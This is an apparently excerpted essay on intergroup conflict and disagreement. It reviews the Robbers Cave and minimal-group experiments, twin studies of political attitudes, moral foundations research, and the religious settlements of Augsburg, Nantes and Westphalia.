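In the summer of 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team brought 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Sherif explains in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the boys were all healthy, did well at school, came from settled Protestant homes and did not know each other. He wanted to rule out background, unhappy childhoods and old grudges as explanations for any conflict between them.

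For about a week the team kept the boys in two groups of 11, out of each other's sight. Each group worked on tasks that needed everyone's effort, and soon had a leader, a hierarchy, favourite songs and a flag. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles went home, leaving nine. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that both groups were impatient to challenge the other before any contest began, and that the Rattlers resented hearing strangers play on "their" baseball field.

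The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other events. The winning side would get a trophy, medals and a four-bladed knife for each boy, and the losers would get nothing. Insults started at the first game. That evening the Eagles lost the tug-of-war and burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin the following night. In the morning the Eagles retaliated with a raid of their own, carrying sticks and bats, then filled socks with rocks in case of another attack. By the end of the week neither group wanted to eat in the same room as the other.

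In Fearon's terms, the boys had very little to bargain over, because the rules gave every prize to the winning side. But the hostility continued after the tournament. Over the next few days the staff brought the groups together seven times, for meals, films and Fourth of July firecrackers, with nothing at stake. The boys sat apart and jeered, and one lunch ended with them throwing bread rolls and mashed potato for about ten minutes.

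A series of problems that neither group could solve alone did reduce the hostility. The staff shut the valve on the camp's water tank, piled boulders over it and stuffed the tap with sacking, so that both groups had to look for the fault as they grew thirsty. Later the boys pooled their money to hire a film and used the tug-of-war rope to pull a stalled food truck. On the last day most of them chose to go home on one bus, and the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone.

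Eagles made up 6.4 per cent of the friends the Rattlers named at the end of the tournament and 36.4 per cent after the shared tasks. The share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. Sherif and colleagues also asked each boy to rate the other group, and unfavourable ratings fell from 53 to 4.5 per cent among the Rattlers and from 76.9 to 22.6 per cent among the Eagles. These are large changes for less than a week, but they come from a single pair of groups. The shared tasks also came after meals and films had failed to reconcile the groups, so the boys may have made peace partly because they were tired of fighting.

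### Middle Grove and the experimenters' part

Sherif had tried nearly the same experiment a year earlier at Middle Grove, New York, with groups called the Panthers and the Pythons, but it failed. Sherif and colleagues say only that the boys came to blame the camp's administration for the friction, which forced the team to stop.

The psychologist Gina Perry studied Sherif's archive and interviewed some of the surviving boys and staff. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes how the Middle Grove boys first spent time together as one group and resented the staff for separating them from their new friends. When a winning team congratulated its opponents, a senior counsellor called the winners soft. Staff inflated scores, and some pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism instead. One boy then found a notebook full of observations,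 which confirmed a rumour that the adults expected the boys to fight.

Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig's remark that each of these camps contained three groups, counting the experimenters. The Middle Grove boys correctly identified the experimenters as their adversary. Their earlier friendships may have helped keep them from turning on each other, but cannot be the whole explanation, because the boys at Sherif's first camp, in Connecticut in 1949, had also made friends before he divided them, and those groups became hostile.

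The team changed its methods for Robbers Cave. Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he thought they would compete harder, and this time the boys had no chance to make friends in the other group. The official account describes much of what the staff did. They adjusted points to keep the scores close, timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find their burned flag before the Eagles arrived, and rigged the final treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win. Perry adds that staff supplied the matches for burning the flag, whereas in Sherif's book one of the boys finds them. The adults also broke up fights and stopped a raid when the Eagles talked of using rocks.

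Her evidence also has limits. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) says that most names are blacked out in the observers' notes, that the men's memories were often hazy, and that she reconstructed some of the dialogue in her book. But the main point hardly depends on memory. Adults who controlled the food, the prizes and the timetable spent three weeks trying to produce a fight, and they failed at one of the two camps. Children can evidently form hostile groups quickly, but they don't do so every time someone divides them.

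Later repeats of Sherif's experiment suggest the same conclusion. Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) watched English scouts who already knew one another compete in their patrols at an annual camp, and found little of the hostility Sherif had described. In Beirut in the 1960s, Lutfy Diab ran a camp for 18 boys, with Christians and Muslims in both groups. Fighting broke out between the two groups and not between the religions, according to Tycholiz's short summary in *Realistic conflict theory (RCT)*. The boys already differed over religion, in a country that would later fight a civil war partly along religious lines, but for those few days that difference mattered less than which group they were in.

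### Tajfel's minimal groups

Sherif's boys had a week to grow attached to their groups and a prize to compete for. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how many such conditions he could remove before members stopped favouring their own group. He planned to start with groups so meaningless that members would show no favouritism, then add conditions one at a time. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970, reported that people favoured their own group even in the most minimal groups he tried.

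The subjects were Bristol schoolboys of 14 and 15. In one experiment they guessed the number of dots on a screen, and in another they chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenter then privately told each boy which group he was in, such as the Klee group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the assignment was actually random and that no boy knew who else was in his group. Each boy then sat alone and divided points worth small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give points to himself.

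He did this by choosing one column from a printed matrix. One matrix had 13 columns, five of which appear here:

| | 1st | 4th | 7th | 10th | 13th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Boy in other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Total paid out | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

The 13th column gives the boy's own group the most points and also has the highest total. The first column is lowest on both counts, but it gives his group its biggest lead. Each step to the left gives the boy in his own group one point less and the outsider two points less, which improves the group's lead by one.

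To measure how much a subject cares about the lead, the experimenter shows him the same matrix again with the groups swapped, so that his own group has the row running from 1 to 25. Now the 13th column is best for his group, for the total and for the lead. In both versions, a subject who wants only to maximise points will choose the 13th column, and one who wants equality will choose the seventh. A subject who chooses further to the left in the first version than in the second is giving up some of his own group's points to keep it ahead. On average the boys did this, though they also cared about fairness and so chose closer to the middle. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys divided the points fairly, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*.

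The amounts were pennies, and the matrix gave the boys little to think about except the two groups. Still, the result is a problem for the view that people favour their own side because they share its aims, since the Klee group had no aims.

### How strong the favouritism is, and what causes it

Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, combined 212 results from experiments in which people could give something up to benefit others. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism. The tendency is modest, and many people treat outsiders as well as they treat insiders.

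Ingroup favouritism also appears well beyond Bristol. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, used webcams to track people's eyes as they made such choices. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that the study found favouritism in every country, though to varying degrees, and that an earlier comparison found less of it in Japan than in the United States. Yang, Schulz and colleagues, in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, have designed a larger test comparing bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a cousin and toward a compatriot. Finding favouritism in twenty countries is good evidence that it is universal or nearly so, but not that evolution selected for it.

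Tajfel and his student John Turner proposed one of the two main explanations, social identity theory, in which people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and so want their own group to compare well with others. This accounts for the boys who accepted less for their own group to keep it ahead of the other. In an experiment by the psychologist Lemyre, being put in a group seemed to threaten people's self-esteem. The chance to discriminate against the other group restored it, but completing a task did not.

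The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that people in these experiments favoured their own group because they expected favours in return. Each of Tajfel's boys would receive whatever the others gave him, so if he assumed that members of his group would look after one another, it made sense to favour them too. *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993), by David Karp, Yamagishi and colleagues, tested this by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever anyone else decided, and those participants did not favour their own group.

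Balliet's team found that a slight favouritism remained even where the recipient could do nothing in return, which Yamagishi's account does not predict. Favouritism was stronger where people depended on each other and where both parties knew each other's group, which suggests that expected reciprocity explains much of it. But reciprocity does not easily explain choices in the left-hand columns of Tajfel's matrix, because a boy who expects favours from his group has no reason to give it fewer points. Outside the laboratory, if Yamagishi is mostly right, outsiders who can reliably return favours should be treated much like insiders, but if favouritism is mainly about status, being able to return favours will help them less.

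Most of the favouritism in these studies consists of helping insiders, with little sign of a wish to hurt anyone. Balliet's team compared how people treated insiders, outsiders and strangers of no stated group, and found that the gap between insiders and outsiders came mainly from extra generosity to insiders. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv tested the motive more directly in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008). Each member of a three-person group could keep tokens worth 2 units apiece or put them in either of two pools. Both pools paid 1 unit per token to everyone in the group, but the second also took 1 unit from each member of a rival group. Contributors overwhelmingly chose the pool that didn't harm the rivals. In some other experiments, people discriminated less when handing out fines than when handing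 out money, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe the evidence on that as mixed.

These experiments therefore support the escalation claim less than their fame suggests. A person who prefers insiders but bears outsiders no ill will has good reason to accept a decent settlement. Favouring friends can still hurt outsiders badly when there is not enough to go round, as when jobs go to people with connections.

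### Infants and young children

If babies took sides before anyone could have taught them to, that would be stronger evidence of an innate tendency than adult behavior is. Neha Mahajan and Karen Wynn (2012) let 11-month-olds choose between two foods and then showed them two puppets, one that liked the same food and one that liked the other. The babies tended to reach for the puppet that shared their taste. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues (2013) found that infants of 9 and 14 months preferred puppets that mistreated a puppet whose taste was opposite to their own.

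A baby who reaches for a similar puppet may like what is familiar without having any notion of a group, and an 11-month-old may have learned that preference. The studies were also small, and a later result has cast doubt on their method. In 2024 a consortium of laboratories called ManyBabies repeated a famous related experiment, in which infants had seemed to prefer a helpful character to an obstructive one, and the babies chose the helper only about half the time. That experiment tested a different preference, but it also relied on babies' choices between two characters.

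Research with slightly older children is closer to Tajfel's. Yarrow Dunham, Andrew Baron and Susan Carey (2011) gave five-year-olds coloured T-shirts at random, and the children liked others in their own colour more and expected better behaviour from them. In *Mere Membership* (2018), Dunham argues that because nobody could have taught children anything about such groups, humans must have a strong predisposition to favour their own. But five-year-olds already know about teams, families and school classes, and may be applying what they have learned. Either way, the experiments concern a readiness to take sides rather than views of what the long-run world should be like, which babies don't have.

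### Which comes first, the group or the moral difference

After the Eagles won their second baseball game, their captain credited their prayers, and another boy said the Rattlers had lost because they swore. The Eagles agreed to stop swearing and decided not to talk to such "bad cussers" any more. Sherif had picked boys from similar churchgoing backgrounds, and the two groups had been trading insults since the day before. After the rivalry had begun, a difference in how to behave came to mark which group a boy belonged to, and then gave the boys another reason to keep apart.

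Something similar can happen in adult politics. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous welfare plan or a strict one and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed whichever plan they thought Democrats favoured, even the strict one, and conservative students backed whichever they thought Republicans favoured, even the generous one. Most denied that the party had influenced them. The effect is not always this large. John Bullock (2011) found that when people learned a fair amount about a policy, its content usually swayed them more than the party label did. Cohen's students also kept their values and came to see the plan as an expression of them, so the party label changed their beliefs about means, in Sowell's sense, but perhaps not about ends.

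People can therefore split into groups first and acquire rival visions afterwards. Many real conflicts may have developed this way, but an experiment cannot show that they did.

There is also good evidence that moral difference can do harm by itself. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a review of four decades of minimal-group studies, which found that people discriminate more when experimenters lead them to see the other group as immoral, and less when experimenters stress equality. The groups in these studies are arbitrary, so the belief about morality must add to the effect of being divided. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) ran Halevy's game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Even in these real groups, people were generally reluctant to pay into the pool that harmed outsiders, except when they regarded the other side as morally objectionable. But Weisel and Böhm could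 not assign people to political parties at random, so a history of threats and insults may explain some of that exception.

Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis (2005) distinguished moral conviction from strong feeling. They asked people how far their view on an issue such as abortion was a matter of right and wrong, and also how extreme, important and certain it was. Moral conviction predicted how much distance people wanted from someone who disagreed with them, even after the researchers controlled for extremity, importance and certainty. In their last study, they put small groups of people with opposing views together and asked them to agree on a procedure for settling the issue, but not on the answer. Groups divided over a moral issue were less friendly and cooperative, and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure, than groups divided over an issue they did not see as moral.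 Sherif's two groups of boys, the Eagles and the Rattlers, did manage to agree on a procedure. They still argued over who should go in to supper first, but by the last days of camp they had settled on taking turns.

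## Twin studies of moral and political disagreement

The people in Skitka's discussion groups already had their moral convictions when they arrived, so experiments on groups cannot explain where such convictions come from, or why people who grew up on the same street hold opposite ones. If these differences are partly genetic, people in every generation will disagree however their parents raise them, and the claim that such disagreement is rooted in human nature will have some basis in biology. Researchers have tested for a genetic influence mainly by comparing twins.

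### Separating genes from upbringing

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins agree more on moral and political questions than fraternal twins do, their greater genetic similarity may be the reason.

The simplest model divides the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. *A* is the share that goes with genes. *C* is the share that goes with the shared environment, meaning anything other than genes that makes twins alike, such as parents and schools. *E* covers everything else, including experiences that only one twin has, chance and errors of measurement. The expected correlations between twins are then:

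identical twins: *r*<sub>I</sub> = *A* + *C*

fraternal twins: *r*<sub>F</sub> = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives *A* = 2(*r*<sub>I</sub> − *r*<sub>F</sub>). Then *C* = 2*r*<sub>F</sub> − *r*<sub>I</sub> and *E* = 1 − *r*<sub>I</sub>.

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005), in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, brought this method into political science. They used a survey of several thousand pairs of American twins, who had answered "yes", "no" or "?" to 28 short phrases such as "death penalty" and "modern art". Each conservative answer added a point to a twin's score and each liberal answer took one away. The scores correlated at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins, so *A* = 2 × (0.65 − 0.43) = 0.44, *C* = 0.86 − 0.65 = 0.21 and *E* = 0.35. The published figures differ slightly because they come from unrounded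 correlations:

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism score | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Average single item | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Property tax | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Astrology | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

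People seem to get their party largely from their upbringing, much as the children of Methodists tend to become Methodists. The shared environment outweighed genes on only four of the 28 items, but three of those were abortion, gay rights and unmarried couples living together. These are closer to disputes about ends than property tax is, so genes may explain less of the variation on the questions that matter most to the claim that such disagreement is rooted in human nature.

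Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined nine studies of more than 12,000 pairs of twins, spanning five democracies and four decades. They found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except a question that used the words "left" and "right". Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, report that in the team's weighted averages, genes accounted for 40% of the variation in ideology, the shared environment for 18% and everything else for 42%.

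### The equal-environments objection

These calculations assume that identical twins' environments make them no more alike in politics than fraternal twins' environments do. Critics such as the political scientist Evan Charney doubt this. Parents may dress identical twins alike, teachers may mix them up, and identical twins often stay closer as adults than fraternal twins do. The formula doubles any error this causes. If similar treatment added only 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the true value of *A* would be 2 × (0.60 − 0.43) = 0.34, not 0.44.

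Alford and colleagues reply that, among twins whose parents believe they are identical, those who really are identical are more alike than those who are fraternal. They add that twins who see each other more often do not agree more, and that the Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart put the heritability of conservatism at 0.56. The Minnesota evidence is limited, because such twins are rare and many of the pairs had met before researchers tested them. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later tested purely environmental explanations with new data and found little support for them.

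Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2012) avoided the objection by testing whether unrelated Swedes who shared slightly more DNA also had slightly more similar political and economic preferences. Their estimates were about half those from twin studies. The method misses rare genetic variants, which should lower its estimates, but twin studies may also overstate the genetic share. Genes therefore have a well-established influence on political attitudes, though the size of that influence remains uncertain.

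Assortative mating, people's tendency to choose similar partners, biases the estimates the other way. If both parents carry genes that lean the same way, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. This makes fraternal twins more like identical twins, so the method counts some genetic influence as shared environment. Spouses' answers in the American survey correlated at 0.41 on the average item and 0.64 on school prayer. When Alford's team allowed for agreement between parents in 304 families, the genetic share of the conservatism score rose from 0.43 to 0.53 and the shared environment fell from 0.22 to 0.11. The same bias could explain part of the large shared-environment figure for abortion.

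### Estimates for different people

Heritability estimates vary between groups of people. According to Schwabe and colleagues, an earlier study of people aged 9 to 75 found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before about age 20 and a clear influence afterwards. One plausible reason is that young adults who leave home choose friends and news that suit their temperament.

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured how much people wanted order and convention, and how much they preferred some groups to rank above others. They predicted that genes would explain more of the variation in these attitudes at older ages, but the genetic share did not differ significantly between the three age groups. Each questionnaire had only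 four items and was not very reliable, so the study could have missed a real difference.

Heritability estimates for some questions differ between countries. Across twelve similar items, the average was 0.32 in the American data and 0.31 in the Australian data. But the estimate for "socialism" was 0.35 in America and 0.14 in Australia, and the estimate for "immigration" in America was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for "nonwhite immigration" in Australia. The difference in wording may explain some of the immigration gap.

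Knowledge of politics may matter even more. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) reports a heritability of 74 per cent among the best-informed fifth of a sample of Minnesota twins, 29 per cent among the less informed half, and 57 per cent overall. People who rarely think about politics may answer questions about it almost at random, or may never learn which policies suit their temperament.

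### What DNA studies have found

Hatemi's team also searched the DNA of about 11,400 people for variants associated with ideology, and none passed the usual statistical threshold. This is likely because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, which researchers can detect only in enormous samples. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) used data on between 611,037 and 1.14 million people, at least fifty times as many. Its 2025 preprint lists 1,257 leading variants associated with five broad personality traits.

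Thousands of small influences normally add up to a continuous spread with most people near the middle, as with height. This is a problem for Alford and colleagues' speculation that genes incline people toward two broad types, though they suggested many people would be mixtures. "Absolutists" want fixed rules, strong leaders and unity against outsiders, while "contextualists" judge case by case and distrust hierarchy. Because people marry others like themselves, Alford's team feared that the divide would last or widen. Such assortative mating widens a continuous spread without splitting it into two camps.

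A genetic variant may also be associated with an attitude without influencing it. For example, the variant might be common in a region that votes left for historical reasons. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by comparing siblings, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. *Personality Genomics* explains that comparing siblings also removes much of the confounding from assortative mating and the home environment.

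Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) found that siblings whose DNA predicted higher intelligence tended to be more liberal, although Edwards told PsyPost that some of the genetic variants used in the prediction may not affect intelligence at all. The political scientist Rafael Ahlskog studied Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958 and found that a higher genetic score for cognitive performance had almost no average effect on economic views. But it moved twins to the left if they came from poorer families and to the right if they came from affluent ones (Petrova, 2026, *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right*).

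Ahlskog suggests that people who find such calculations easier are better at working out which policies favour their class. He therefore expected no such reversal on issues like immigration and animal rights, where class interest gives less guidance. Higher scores went with less conservative views on those issues in both rich and poor families. His sample grew up while Sweden was building its welfare state and class dominated its politics, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. But if he is right, some genetic influence on politics works through how people judge the means to their goals, and twins could disagree about taxes while wanting much the same things from life.

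### Why "heritable" does not mean "innate"

These figures measure only heritability, one of the three senses of "innate". They do not show that an attitude is universal or that evolution selected for it. In the American survey, opinions of property tax were as heritable as those on any other item, and opinions of astrology were nearly as heritable. Early humans had no property tax, so genes must affect such opinions indirectly, through temperament, ability or the company people choose.

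Heritable attitudes can still change, as average height has. If every twin became ten points more liberal, the correlations and the estimate of heritability would stay the same. Something like this happened with gay rights, which had a heritability of 0.28 in the American survey. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's US polls rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s, far too fast for a change in the population's genes to explain it. People with a traditional temperament may still have been more doubtful than their neighbours by then, but many of them had become much more supportive.

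*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) follows twins over time and attributes changes in their ideology to environmental influences. Influences that affected both twins mattered on social issues, while each twin's own experiences mattered too on economic issues.

### Bodily responses to threat

Genes don't directly encode opinions about issues such as immigration, so a genetic account needs a trait that links genes to opinions. The best-known candidate was sensitivity to threat. In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues, including Alford and Hibbing, studied 46 adults in Nebraska who had strong political views. They measured how much participants' skin sweated at frightening pictures, such as a large spider on someone's face, and how hard they blinked at a sudden loud noise. Those who reacted more strongly tended to favour defence spending, the death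 penalty and the Iraq War, while those who reacted less tended to favour foreign aid and gun control.

Bert Bakker and colleagues (2020) registered their methods and analysis in advance, then repeated the experiment with 202 people. They also ran looser versions with 352 Americans and 81 people in the Netherlands. Conservatives did not reliably react more strongly than liberals. Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues (2022) ran large studies in Denmark and the United States, re-examined the published data, and concluded that sweating is a poor measure of how sensitive a person is to threat. But people's own reports of how the pictures made them feel were associated with ideology.

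Liberals and conservatives may still differ in how they experience danger, but there is no good evidence that their bodies respond to it differently. Self-reports are weaker evidence of a biological cause than physical responses would be, because people may describe their feelings in ways that suit their politics.

### Moral foundations theory

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues looked for the link in moral intuitions instead. According to their moral foundations theory, evolution has prepared people to value several distinct things, and each culture builds its own morality from them. The original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the researchers' questionnaire, people rate how much considerations such as suffering or disrespect for authority matter when they judge right and wrong, and how far they agree with a set of moral statements. Jesse Graham,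 Haidt and Brian Nosek (2009) found that American liberals gave most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighed all five more evenly. If that is correct, many political opponents differ about ends, because one side values loyalty or sanctity for its own sake and the other hardly does.

Graham and colleagues (2011) found similar political differences in many parts of the world, but their subjects were volunteers on an English-language website. Burak Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) found that the five-part structure fitted data from 30 countries better than simpler structures did. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020), using a shorter questionnaire in 27 countries, could not reproduce the five-part structure. Haidt's group has since revised its questionnaire with data from 25 populations and divided fairness into equality and proportionality, meaning reward according to contribution.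 People in many cultures evidently care about more than harm and fairness, but the number of foundations depends partly on which questions researchers ask.

The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks that all moral judgements are ultimately about harm. In his view, someone who condemns flag-burning believes that it hurts somebody or something, and people on opposing sides disagree mostly about who is vulnerable. If he is right, many disputes that appear to be about ends would really be about facts.

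There is also evidence against the claim that the moral foundations are innate and shape people's politics. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found that individuals' scores changed considerably over time, that these changes did little to predict later changes in their politics, and that there was little evidence of heritability. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates have since reported substantial heritability using models that allow for errors in the questionnaire, so whether the foundations are heritable remains unsettled. Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith (2019) found that people's ideology predicted their later moral foundations better than the reverse. Some people may take a side first and adopt moral views that fit it afterwards, as the boys at Robbers Cave did.

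### Disagreement that returns in every generation

A modest version of the disagreement claim still holds. People differ in temperament partly for genetic reasons, and every generation will contain some who want order and some who want novelty. Parents and schools can change what people argue about, but probably cannot raise a generation with no such differences. It is less certain that these differences amount to disagreement about ends. None of the 28 items is about what the long-run world should be like, and two people can disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murder. Whether people would still differ about ends after careful reflection is a separate question.

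Genes are only one source of lasting disagreement. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.65 and follow a bell curve, the twins differ on average about 59 per cent as much as two people picked at random. Some of that difference is measurement error, but a population of genetically identical people would probably still disagree about politics.

These differences exist within every town and family. By the same calculation, the fraternal twins in the American survey differed about three-quarters as much as strangers did. The differences therefore do not explain conflict, since something else has to sort people into opposing sides and give them a reason to fight. A population's mix of temperaments also changes far too slowly to explain why wars start and stop. Sweden fought Denmark and Russia repeatedly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but it has not gone to war with a neighbour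 since 1814.

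## The European wars of religion and experiments on sacred values

Between the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 and the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, Catholics and Protestants in western Europe fought for decades while openly holding different views of the highest good. Many believed that the other side's worship insulted God and led souls to hell, so the period is about as good a test as history offers of whether rival visions of the good cause wars. The disagreement came before the fighting. In *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*, the historian Benedict (2016) dates French Protestants' first withdrawals into their own illegal churches to 1555, seven years before the first civil war.

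The theologian Cavanaugh (1995) notes in *A Fire Strong Enough to Consume the House* that Protestant reformers and their Catholic opponents both expected the state to uphold the true religion. This shared belief also made settlement harder, because it meant that a dispute about how to worship was also a dispute about who should rule.

### The Peace of Augsburg

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred principalities, bishoprics and cities, mostly German, under an elected emperor. Charles V, a Catholic, defeated an alliance of Lutheran princes in 1547 but lost to another in 1552. As *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* recounts, he refused to take responsibility for a peace with the Lutherans, so his brother Ferdinand negotiated it. The negotiators soon saw that they would not agree on doctrine. According to the extracts in RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, they put that question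 off because they expected many more wars if they delayed peace until they had settled it.

German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* gives the terms in translation. The emperor and the princes promised not to make war on one another over religion. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disliked his choice could sell their property, pay their dues and leave. Cities that already had both faiths had to keep both. Lutheran princes kept the church property they had confiscated before 1552. The peace did not protect Calvinists, Anabaptists or any other group. It thus let a few hundred rulers choose their religion, while most of their subjects could only move if they disagreed. All parties described the peace as provisional until Christians reunited.

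Catholics and Protestants could not agree on what should happen if a Catholic bishop who also ruled a territory became a Protestant. Ferdinand decreed that such a bishop must give up his office and lands to a Catholic successor. Protestants never formally recognised this rule, and Catholics never recognised Ferdinand's separate declaration protecting Protestant nobles and townspeople in the bishops' lands, according to *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*.

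The rule about bishops affected the balance of power as well as worship. Seven electors chose the emperor, and three of them were already Protestants when a fourth, the archbishop of Cologne, converted in 1582 and tried to keep his lands. Four Protestant votes could have ended the Catholic Habsburgs' hold on the throne. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out. Like the Finnish islands in Fearon's example, Cologne would have given whoever gained it a stronger position in the next dispute.

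Calvinism also spread, though the Peace of Augsburg did not clearly protect it. The ruler of the Palatinate, one of the Protestant electors, adopted it in the 1560s. By 1609 the Empire's Protestant and Catholic princes had formed rival military alliances. Even so, the peace kept most of the Empire out of religious war for 63 years, until a revolt by Bohemian Protestants began the Thirty Years' War in 1618. In 1629, Emperor Ferdinand II's armies were winning and he thought nobody could stop him, so he imposed the Catholic reading of the peace and ordered Protestants to hand back the church lands they had taken since 1552.

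### The Edict of Nantes

France had eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598. The first seven ended with royal edicts that gave the Huguenots, or French Protestants, some right to worship, but none lasted. Henry IV, who inherited the throne as a Protestant in 1589 and became a Catholic in 1593, issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598.

The edict let Huguenots live anywhere in France without being forced to act against their conscience. They could worship publicly only in specified places, none within five leagues of Paris. They could hold any public office, but had to pay tithes to Catholic priests and keep Catholic holidays, as the excerpts in Macmillan's *Legislating Tolerance* show. Catholics regained the right to celebrate mass everywhere. Even the Huguenot port of La Rochelle had to allow it, according to History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598*.

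The Huguenots' strongest protection was the right to keep garrisons, which Henry granted in a warrant separate from the edict's main text. History of War puts the number of garrisoned towns at about 200, while Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* counts 150 places of refuge, 51 of them strongholds. A king needed the high courts' cooperation to repeal the main articles, because the courts had registered them. But he could withdraw the warrant at any time, and it expired after eight years unless he renewed it.

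The Huguenots lost their garrisons before they lost their freedom of worship. Henry's son Louis XIII defeated them in three wars in the 1620s and starved La Rochelle into surrender. The chronology in BnF's *Le protestantisme et la France en questions* records that in 1629 Louis XIII abolished their strongholds and political assemblies but confirmed their freedom of worship. Musée protestant's *Protestantism under the rule of the Edict of Nantes* observes that from then on they could not defend their cause by force. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, banned Protestant worship and ordered Huguenots to have their newborn children baptised as Catholics.

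The Huguenots were disarmed when they lost their strongholds, but Louis XIV did not revoke the edict until 56 years later, so something else must have protected them in the meantime. *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (van der Linden, 2022) points to France's foreign wars. While Louis was fighting abroad, forcing the Huguenots to convert would have risked a second war at home. Treaties in 1678 and 1684 removed that danger. By then he was also billeting soldiers in Huguenot homes until the families converted, and the apparent success of this method encouraged him to revoke the edict.

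Van der Linden gives equal weight to memory. Henry had ordered his subjects to treat the wars "as things that had never been". Instead, Catholics and Protestants each taught their children about the other side's massacres. By the 1660s, when nearly everyone who had taken part was dead, both sides were citing crimes from the wars to demand retribution. A disagreement about God can evidently leave grievances that give the fighters' grandchildren a new reason to fight.

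Louis had the power to close every Protestant church in France, but he could not make the Huguenots into Catholics. About 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants escaped abroad, although he had forbidden them to leave. Others worshipped in secret in fields and caves, and rebels in the southern mountains held out until 1710.

### What changed at Westphalia

The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's people. It ended in "a stalemate", according to Bloomsburg University's *Wars, Religion, and State-Building 1540-1660*. Negotiators in the Westphalian cities of Münster and Osnabrück restored the Augsburg peace and extended it to Calvinists, as German History in Documents and Images notes. They also fixed several of its faults.

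The most useful provision in the treaties of Westphalia returned church property and public worship in most of the Empire to their status on 1 January 1624 and fixed them there. A prince who changed his faith could no longer make his subjects follow him, so a conversion like the archbishop of Cologne's no longer threatened to change a whole territory's religion. When a religious question came up in the Diet, the Empire's assembly, Catholic and Protestant members met separately and could decide only by agreement, so the Catholic majority could not outvote the Protestants. France and Sweden guaranteed the treaties.

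Both sides claimed the prince-bishopric of Osnabrück, and the negotiators arranged for Catholic bishops to alternate there with Protestant princes from the house of Brunswick. This lasted until the bishopric ceased to be a separate state in the early nineteenth century.

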